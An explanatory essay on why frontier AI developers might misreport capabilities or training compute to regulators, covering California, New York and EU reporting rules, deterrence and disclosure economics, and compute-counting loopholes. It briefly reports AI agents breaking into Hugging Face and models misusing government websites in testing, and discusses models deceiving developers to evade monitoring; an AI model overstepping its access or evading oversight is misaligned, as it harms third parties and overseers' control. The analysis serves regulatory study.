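# Why AI developers might misreport capabilities to regulators, and what makes their reports credible

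## What developers must report and what counts as a misreport

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the top of current capability. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in the European Union, California and New York required those companies to report on their models to public authorities. The authorities can check little of what they receive, because the company holds the training records, test results and incident logs, and before release it often has the only access to the model.

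A developer could use that position to underreport, by telling an authority that a model is less capable, or took less computing power to train, than the developer knows or could readily find out. It could also overreport, by claiming more capability or progress than the evidence supports. Either can benefit the developer, in different circumstances. But a report can break the law only where a duty to report or a ban on false statements applies, and the existing duties cover fewer aspects of capability than a newcomer would probably guess.

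### Compute, tests and the documents built on them

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that shape its output, through arithmetic on text and other data. Each arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. Current laws set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about four months. Compute is a practical trigger for legal requirements because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. It is still a proxy for capability, since two models trained with equal compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

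A capability evaluation tests the model itself. Evaluators might ask it graduate-level virology questions, have it find a set of software flaws, or give it a programming job that would take a person a week. The score depends on the model and on elicitation, which is the evaluators' effort to get the model's best performance. The same model may fail when given one attempt and no help, but succeed with tools, clear instructions and ten attempts, so a low score can result from poor elicitation as well as from limited ability.

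Developers usually publish test results in a system card (or model card), which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. In a separate standing document, called a frontier AI framework, the developer states how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including which test results would require it to add protections. The developer writes both documents, so it reports its results against criteria it set itself.

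### Who reports what, to whom and when

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Heavier duties for | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | No revenue test |
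| Notice that a model crosses the threshold | None | None | To the Commission, within two weeks |
| Risk and test results | Public summary at release; summary on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months | Public summary at release; summary on internal use to the Department of Financial Services every three months | Technical documentation, when the AI Office asks for it |
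| Incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay", to the AI Office |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days.

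"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

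Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show materially increased catastrophic risk.

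New York's legislators adopted most of these definitions when they amended the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in final form on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), singled out the 72-hour deadline as a departure from California's model. The difference in when the clock starts may matter more. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has. New York's rule therefore leaves a company less room to put off reporting by not looking closely at an odd log.

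The rules for quarterly summaries on internal use differ similarly. A developer in California may choose another "reasonable schedule" and need only notify the state. In New York, the Department of Financial Services has to agree to it, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The department can also write further reporting rules. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois will have its own law, SB 315, from the beginning of 2027, with a 72-hour window and essentially the same definition of an incident.

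Under the European rules, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer may try to rebut the presumption. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. What counts as a serious incident is in dispute. OpenAI notified the AI Office after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, since the break-in caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance also covers cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. The AI Office nonetheless judged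 the disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry.

### The federal position in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They also had to report who held the weights and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

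The present arrangement rests on an agreement of 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, though reports from December name SpaceX, xAI's parent, instead of xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, independent audits, and review by a board committee (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement.

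Ten days later, the language became stricter. After Anthropic told the government that its models had misused government websites during testing, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that notification "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed their statement in full. The leaders named no penalty and cited no statute. They also didn't define "incident", so it is hard to say what a company would have to do, or fail to do, to be in breach.

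The task force has since begun to work out the details but has not yet imposed any binding requirements. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build the system through which developers report, and that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices. The ninth is "Notify Government". The guidance defines a control incident as "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures",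 whether or not anyone is hurt. This is far wider than California's definition and is the broadest definition of a reportable event in the United States.

On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines for parts of the accord. Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. It is still true, as Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November, that no federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its model has broken out of a test.

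The state laws are therefore the only binding American rules of this kind, but they are not entirely secure. Davis Polk points to Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, in which President Trump raised the prospect of lawsuits against states over their AI laws. California and New York may also each let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. No such standard existed when New York completed its law.

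### How much of this concerns capability

None of these laws requires developers to report generally on what their models can do. The closest requirement in California and New York is a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, which covers capabilities only where they bear on weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, or loss of control. The developer assesses the model against thresholds it set in its own framework. The summary might omit a model's ability to greatly speed up the company's research if the company saw no link between that ability and the listed risks.

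Training compute is an indirect sign of a model's capabilities, and California and New York make little use of it. It decides which companies their laws cover, but no company has to report the figure, and each works out for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 FLOP. New York's large developers must file a disclosure statement, but it only has to list names, addresses and owners of 5% or more. The California Legislature seems to have seen the weakness, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on the definitions, with the aim of making them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The EU comes closer to direct reporting. Its developers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the EU's compute threshold, and their technical documentation must include the training compute and evaluation results, though the AI Office sees that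 documentation only on request.

A model that breaks into another company's systems reveals by accident that it can do so, whatever its test scores were. California's legislators justified incident reporting partly as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge". But developers don't have to report incidents below the legal threshold, so the state may learn nothing from them. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials put the Hugging Face break-in below the mandatory threshold. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

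Models that a company keeps for its own use are the hardest for outsiders to learn about. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which in California means making the model available to a third party for something other than development or testing. Until then, the state learns about the model mainly from the developer's confidential quarterly summary.

### Five things that look alike

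A hypothetical developer is large enough that every duty in California's law applies to it. Under its framework, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of how well it can help with biological weapons, the company must add safeguards before release.

The plainest form of underreporting is a false statement, such as a company publishing that its model fell short of a capability threshold when the model passed it. California forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. A misstatement is material if it is important enough to change the decision of the person relying on it. Because the ban covers only those subjects, a false boast about the model's skill in mathematics would probably not break it, though investors might have a complaint of their own. New York has the same ban,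 but Davis Polk observes that the act provides no enforcement against false statements about catastrophic risk itself, only against those about the framework.

Now suppose the company tested the model twice, getting a low score from a careless test and a score over the line from a proper one, and published only the low score. Every sentence in the report would be true, but the omission would be misleading. The word "misleading" in the ban looks broad enough to cover this, and so does the separate duty to summarise results. The ban would be harder to apply to total silence, because it applies to statements. Some omissions are lawful. California allows developers to redact what they must to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they keep the full text for five years and describe what they removed and why, so the reader at least knows that something is missing. In the EU, the Commission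 can fine a developer for answering a request with incomplete or false information.

An accurate report can still break California's law if it is late. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a company that discovers one on the first of the month and reports it on the twentieth has broken the law. The developer doesn't have to finish its investigation within the 15 days, because it may file an amended report afterwards. Whether a report is late depends on when the company "discovered" the incident, and the best evidence of that is usually inside the company.

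Threshold avoidance means keeping a model's training compute below the level that triggers legal duties. If a company stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and doesn't train the model further, that model brings it no duties under California's law, which sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Firms often plan around legal thresholds, and the company has deceived nobody because avoidance involves no statement. Compute structuring means dividing or disguising work that really exceeds 10^26 FLOP so that the total seems to stay below it. Giving an authority a false account of that work is underreporting.

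Last, the company may test the model properly and report a score below the threshold, and six months later someone finds a way to prompt the model that reveals the dangerous ability. The report was wrong, but the error was honest. California exempts a statement if it was made in good faith and was also "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere belief based on a careless test does not qualify. From outside, though, this company's report could be identical to the report from the company that tested twice and published the low score. The two companies' test records would differ, but SB 53 gives the state a routine right to summaries of the assessments and not to the underlying records.

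## When a false report pays

Economists have a standard way to analyse choices like the one made by the company that tested its model twice and published the low score. The developer first learns what its model can do, then sends a report, which may or may not be accurate. Its readers then act on the report, and their actions leave the developer better or worse off. The readers who matter most are the regulator, which may impose duties; rival developers, which may speed up or slow down their own research; and investors, who decide how much money to put in.

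### The gain from each audience

Let G stand for what the developer gains from a false report compared with a true one, before any punishment. It is a sum with one term for each audience:

G = G(regulator) + G(rivals) + G(investors)

Any of these terms can be negative. When a developer underreports a model's capabilities, the regulator's term is usually positive, because a model that seems to fall short of a threshold needs fewer safeguards and can ship sooner. The investors' term is usually negative, because a company whose model seems weaker attracts less capital.

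The rivals' term could be positive or negative. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory whose safety warning also gives a competitor a hint of its progress. If the competitor can still catch up, the hint makes it speed up, so the laboratory gains by hiding its progress. If the competitor can no longer catch up, the hint discourages it, so a laboratory would like rivals to believe it has such a lead even when it doesn't.

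An audience adds to the sum only if the report reaches it. California's transparency reports are public, so all three audiences can read them. The quarterly summaries on internal use go to the state in confidence, so unless they leak, the other two audiences add nothing. The same company could therefore have good reason to be honest in its public report and dishonest in its confidential one.

### How large the penalty has to be

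Let p be the probability that someone detects the false report, and F the loss that follows, which includes any fine and also lost contracts and reputation. Suppose that detection wipes out the gain as well, as when the regulator discovers the falsehood before release and imposes the safeguards after all. The false report then earns G with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p, so it is worth (1 − p)G − pF on average. The true report is worth zero, since G measures the difference between the two. Truth pays when the first figure is no greater than zero, which rearranges to:

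p(G + F) ≥ G

If the developer keeps the gain even after someone catches it, the false report is worth G − pF, and truth pays when:

pF ≥ G

If a false report would earn a developer $20 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, the penalty needed to deter it is at least $180 million when a caught developer forfeits the gain and $200 million when it keeps the gain. At a one-in-two chance, these figures fall to $20 million and $40 million. Forfeiture always lowers the required penalty by exactly the amount of the gain, so it helps more when detection is likely. In this example, it cuts the penalty by half at a one-in-two chance of detection but by only a tenth at one in ten.

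The second condition is probably the safer assumption for frontier AI. If a developer skips safeguards in March and its false report is discovered in December, it has had nine months to sell the model and use it for research. A court could make the developer pay, but it couldn't give a rival those months back.

A false report may also cost less to produce than a true one. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a formal model of agents that submit their reasoning for audit, derives the first condition and adds the cost of preparing each report. The paper swaps the two costs by mistake, but its own expressions for expected payoff imply that p(G + F) must be at least G plus the cost of the honest report minus the cost of the false one. The correction matters for capability reports because finding out what a model can do takes expensive testing, while a careless test yields a low score cheaply.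 If the honest test costs $5 million more, the $180 million penalty in the example has to rise to $230 million.

### When readers treat silence as bad news

Everything so far relies on somebody catching the developer. Under some conditions, readers can protect themselves without this by assuming the worst about whatever a company leaves out.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, they know that the seller knows the number, and the seller cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Withholding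 information never raises the price, so the seller may as well disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who may conceal data but not falsify them, and mentions a firm dealing with its regulator as another case. For AI, this would mean that if a regulator treated every missing test result as the most dangerous possible one, developers would soon hand over all their results.

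That hope depends on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. Milgrom's buyer can check both the salesman's data and his statement "I have reported everything I know." California's redaction rule helps a little, because it requires a company to describe what it removed. But if a company runs a test and never mentions it, readers can't tell from the report that anything is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns of reports that cover only models with safeguards already applied. Those models look less dangerous than they would if a user bypassed the safeguards.

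A reader with access to all the data may not have time to read it. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the data, and the salesman shows him the most favourable pieces. The buyer still isn't fooled, because he assumes that the pieces he didn't see are no better than the worst one he saw, but he can do this only if he knows that there are more.

Unravelling also fails if the sender might not know the answer. Ronald Dye shows in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that when managers are sometimes uninformed, one with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a regulator often cannot tell whether a developer has run a given test. A duty to publish may also reduce testing. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno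 and colleagues (2026) warn that developers may avoid looking closely at their own practices so that they don't find anything they would have to disclose.

What counts as "the worst" can be less clear for an AI developer than for an apple seller. The seller always wants the box to seem fuller, so buyers know in which direction to be sceptical. The developer may want to look harmless to the regulator but highly capable to investors. If it publishes nothing about its model's hacking ability, the regulator might suspect that the ability is high, while investors might suspect that it is low.

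People also seem to be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. An AI regulator gets little such feedback, because it sees a few reports a year from a handful of companies and may never learn which were incomplete.

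### When disclosure helps competitors

A company can also have an innocent reason to withhold information. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia extended the models of Grossman and Milgrom by adding a cost that a firm bears when it publishes something its competitors can use. In the result, which Zhu (2015) describes in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the firm publishes news above a threshold and withholds the rest.

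A simplified version shows why. Suppose a firm's news is worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and publishing it costs 10. A firm with news worth 20 ends up with 10 if it publishes. If all firms below 20 stay silent, investors value a silent firm at their average, which is also 10. Firms with news worth more than 20 therefore publish, and those with less stay silent. If publishing costs 30, the threshold rises to 60. If it costs nothing, every firm publishes, as in Grossman and Milgrom's result. When publishing has a cost, investors can't tell whether a silent firm's news is bad or just not good enough to justify that cost.

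A regulator can therefore infer little from a developer's silence. According to Charnock and colleagues, such a developer might fear that details of how it divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to accelerate. They propose that developers report the computing figures in high-level summaries or confidentially. They also suggest that developers tell auditors and regulators which model family an internal model belongs to, then tell the public after a short delay. The delay fits the theory well because, as Zhu notes, disclosure may do the developer less harm as time passes, which lowers the threshold for disclosing.

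Verrecchia's model assumes that disclosure costs a firm the same whatever the news, which fits AI badly. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from a rival's extra effort than one without. Ding builds in that difference and finds that, where warnings prompt rivals to speed up, the more advanced laboratories withhold them more often. These are the laboratories a regulator would most want to know about, whereas the firms that stay quiet in Verrecchia's model are those with weaker news.

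A confidential report avoids most of this drawback, since rivals don't see it. But investors don't see it either, and they may have been the company's reason to tell the truth.

### When a second audience keeps a company honest

Grossman, Milgrom and Verrecchia all rule out lying, but *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) allows it. Farrell and Gibbons ask when listeners can believe a speaker's claims even though nobody can verify them and making them doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff.

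The speaker knows which of two situations holds. For each audience and each situation, the model has a number for how much the speaker gains if that audience believes the truth instead of the falsehood. An audience that hears the speaker in private can trust him only if its number is zero or more in both situations. In public, both audiences hear the same claim, so they can trust him only if their numbers add up to zero or more in each situation.

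A strong reason to be honest with one audience can therefore outweigh a weak temptation to lie to the other. Temptations to lie in opposite directions can also cancel out. A firm would like the agencies that rate its bonds to think it is rich and its trade union to think it is poor, so neither should believe what it tells them in private, but both might believe a public statement. But a strong temptation to lie to one audience can also stop the other from believing statements it would have believed in private. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that could speak credibly to the capital market in private. If the firm cares more about scaring off a new competitor, the market can't believe its statements when the competitor hears them too.

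In an example with invented figures, an AI developer whose strong model passes for a weak one saves $20 million in obligations but loses $30 million in investment. If the developer's model is weak but passes for a strong one, the company gains $30 million in investment and takes on $20 million in obligations.

| False report | Effect through the regulator | Effect through investors | Net gain if public | Net gain if confidential |
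|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model reported as weak | +$20 million | −$30 million | −$10 million | +$20 million |
| Weak model reported as strong | −$20 million | +$30 million | +$10 million | −$20 million |

The developer of the strong model reports truthfully in public even with no threat of a fine, because underreporting would cost it $10 million overall. In a confidential report, underreporting would gain it $20 million, so it underreports unless audits deter it. If the penalty is $40 million and the developer keeps its gain when caught, audits have to catch the lie at least half the time to deter it. If it also forfeits the gain, they have to catch the lie at least a third of the time.

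The weak model's developer does the reverse. It reports honestly in confidence but exaggerates in public, where overreporting brings in $10 million more than it costs. SB 53's ban on false statements would probably not cover an exaggerated claim about programming skill.

Readers then learn little from the strong developer's honest report, because the weak developer publishes the same claim. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, the sum is negative in one of the two situations, so nobody should take the public report at face value. Investors could fix this by checking products before they pay. If checking cut the gain from exaggeration to $15 million, that gain would no longer cover the $20 million in obligations, and both developers would report truthfully in public.

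Competition can make underreporting profitable again. Suppose that hiding the strong model also keeps a competitor from speeding up, and that this is worth $15 million to the developer. Underreporting in public then yields 20 + 15 − 30, a gain of $5 million, so the investors' influence is no longer enough to deter it.

The cheap-talk model leaves out fines and assumes that a report affects the company only through what readers believe. Farrell and Gibbons point out that this assumption fails for tax, because a firm's tax bill depends directly on the profit it reports. Similarly, when a developer tells the European Commission that its model has crossed the compute threshold, the notice itself has legal consequences.

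Tax also offers some evidence that a second audience can be a weak deterrent to false reporting. According to the University of Michigan's *Firms are willing to pay taxes on fraudulent earnings to avoid suspicion*, Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew studied companies accused of inflating their earnings. On average, the companies paid 11 cents in extra income tax for each dollar of inflated profit. The extra tax gave them a reason to report honestly, but evidently not a strong enough one. They could have given the tax authority a lower figure, but the researchers concluded that they paid the tax because a mismatch might have aroused suspicion.

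### Whether a written record is enough

That fear of a mismatch gives some support to Charnock and colleagues' view that developers "face only weak incentives to mislead" in their reports on internal models. They argue that the frameworks SB 53 requires create a written record that regulators can consult if a company's safety claims are "later found to be incomplete, inaccurate, or misleading".

In the deterrence condition, a record mainly raises F, because a company finds it harder to explain away a claim it put in writing. It may also raise p a little, since a fixed claim is easier to contradict than a vague one. But the phrase "later found" presupposes detection, and if p is zero, no penalty is large enough to deter a false report. The record contains only what the developer claimed, so showing that the claim was false also requires the test logs, the model or a witness. The same paper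 acknowledges that outsiders may be unable to verify a report and that a developer could understate its risks, and it notes that SB 53 doesn't directly require outside evaluation.

A smaller penalty can deter a false report if the record stays open to checking for a long time. Suppose a lie is worth $20 million, the company keeps the gain, and each quarter brings a 5% chance of exposure. If the record can be checked for only one quarter, the penalty must be $400 million to offset the gain on average. Over eight quarters, the chance of exposure rises to about 34%, and the required penalty falls to about $59 million. This works only if someone checks again every quarter with new evidence.

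Developers can also change the record. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks and describes a nonprofit, The Midas Project, that logs unannounced edits to AI companies' policies. Some of these edits may go undisclosed by oversight, because the people who write a list of changes can include only the ones they know about. California requires developers to justify material changes publicly, which should make such edits rarer. Outsiders can also save old copies of a public framework, but not of a confidential summary.

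So the view is fairly convincing for public claims about released models, which thousands of outsiders can test, but much less convincing for the paper's subject, confidential claims about internal models. Rivals and investors can't see those models, and outside testers usually have no access. There are exceptions. According to an addition made to the paper after submission, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities. Such access raises p in a way that a written record alone cannot, but SB 53 would have let any of the four companies refuse it.

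## Staying below the compute threshold

Staying below the compute threshold is attractive because a company that doesn't have to report can't be penalized for a false report. How hard this is depends on what compute counts towards the total. The laws set the threshold as a single number but leave much unspecified about how to count towards it.

### How developers estimate compute

Compute appeals to legislators partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote in a 2025 article with policy staff at Google DeepMind that an auditor can also check the figure afterwards and that figures from different companies are comparable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number.

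For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training run. The factor of 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in per token: about two when the model processes the token, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameter.

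Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^11 parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just below California's threshold of 10^26.

The company could also start from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the average share of that peak the chips reach. If the company has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, and they average 40% of that peak, together they perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP a second and finish the run in about 130 days. The two methods should roughly agree. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses such agreement as one way to verify a declared total.

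Neither method is exact. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and part of that range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### What goes into the total

The main run is rarely all the computing that goes into a model. Suppose the company spends another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP either generating synthetic data (training text written by another model), training a larger "teacher" model for this one to learn from, or training the model further after the main run. The total is then 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, and whether the model has crossed California's threshold depends on how the company used the extra computing.

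| Use of the extra compute | California, SB 53 | EU, Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the same model | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Does not count |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, reprints the definition in SB 53, which includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Further training therefore takes the company over the threshold. Whether the other two uses count is debatable. A strict reader could say that synthetic data are part of what the model "was trained using", while a company might reply that the legislature listed what it wanted to include and left them out. The same argument could arise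 in New York, which shares most of California's definitions.

In the EU, the main run alone is nine times the threshold, so the extra compute doesn't affect whether the model crosses it. It would matter for a model a tenth the size. The European Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. But it may leave out the compute used to train a teacher model or a reward model (a separate model that grades answers during training), as well as compute used for safety tests and failed experiments.

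Lawyers read the exception for teacher models differently. A 2025 post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, takes the guidelines to mean that a smaller model made from a larger one inherits the larger one's compute. The annex to the guidelines suggests that it doesn't. The post may still be right about the outcome in some cases, because the guidelines elsewhere treat everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as work on the same model. A company that shrinks its own large model might then have the same duties for the small version, regardless of how much compute that version used. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

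Staying below a cumulative threshold also becomes harder with time. After a main training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the company has 10^25 FLOP left under California's law for all later improvements to the model combined. If the company keeps updating the model instead of replacing it, it will probably use up the remainder.

### The dispute over what to leave out

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count much more than the Commission does. They propose seven principles:

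1. Count all the compute and money a developer actually spends on a project, including data preparation, teacher models and versions it later drops.
2. Leave out resources that others have made freely available. Regulators might still count those that the same developer released recently, for instance within the past six months.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, so that safety doesn't push a company over the line.
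4. Let developers use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exclusion.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which is enough to trigger the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

The sixth principle addresses how a company could lower its total cost or its total compute by changing its mix of data. Text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while text written by models is cheap but takes a lot of compute.

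The first principle is the one in dispute. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, advised counting only end-to-end training and excluding discarded branches (versions that a developer began and abandoned) and recomputation (repeating calculations to save memory). Casper and colleagues object that a developer could then omit substantial parts of its work.

The industry's position has some merit. The count is supposed to indicate what a model can do, and an abandoned branch may add nothing to that. If abandoned work counted, a company that made more mistakes would have a higher total than one that arrived at an identical model with fewer. But this argument fails when a company trains five versions and keeps the best, because the other four helped it find a better model. The Commission applies that logic to synthetic samples, siding with Casper and colleagues,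 but it is closer to the Forum on recomputation and failed experiments.

The best-known example of a narrow count is the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report that its model DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million to train. Casper and colleagues call this misleadingly low because V3 had learned from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the figure left out the cost of training R1. DeepSeek's technical report did state that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments.

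The $6 million figure probably omitted larger costs than the teacher model's. DeepSeek built that teacher, R1, on V3's base model, whose cost was already included, and reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the additional training had cost about $294,000. If that is roughly right for the version that taught V3, adding it would raise the total by about 5%. The research and failed experiments could easily have cost much more, but DeepSeek published no figure for them. No law required it to, and the $6 million was accurate for what it described. But a regulator that accepted the same method of counting would have received a poor measure of what it takes to build such a model.

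### Four routes to more capability per counted FLOP

Even a complete count of training compute can understate a model's capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can raise capability without a matching rise in training compute. Developers use these techniques for ordinary commercial reasons, so it is hard for a law to treat their use as evasion. The paper predates SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines, which address some of the issues it raises.

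Fine-tuning is further training on selected data after the main run. It needs comparatively little compute because the model already has its general abilities. Biden's executive order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, the point at which they expect a detectable general improvement. The California and EU laws set no minimum. In the worked example, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning is 17% of the main run, so it counts under both the proposal and the laws. At 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 14%, it counts only under the laws, but including it still takes the model's total over 10^26.

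The 15% rule also looks too generous now that developers train models to reason step by step. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. The proposal would not have counted the extra training. The laws do count it, but a 10% increase adds little to the total. This mattered less when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, because the first stage of training then took 90–99% of the compute.

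The EU's rule is looser when a different company does the fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a developer's duties only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company can't know that figure and the original model carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

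Model reuse includes distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger teacher's outputs. The student gains abilities that took the teacher a great deal of compute to develop, while its own compute count stays low. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They suggest either regulating every student whose teacher was above the threshold, or dividing the threshold by ten for reused models. Dividing by ten seems too blunt as a general rule, since in one of the experiments they cite, the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a factor of two and a half. The first suggestion doesn't require an estimate of the saving. The Commission, however, excludes the teacher's training from the student's count.

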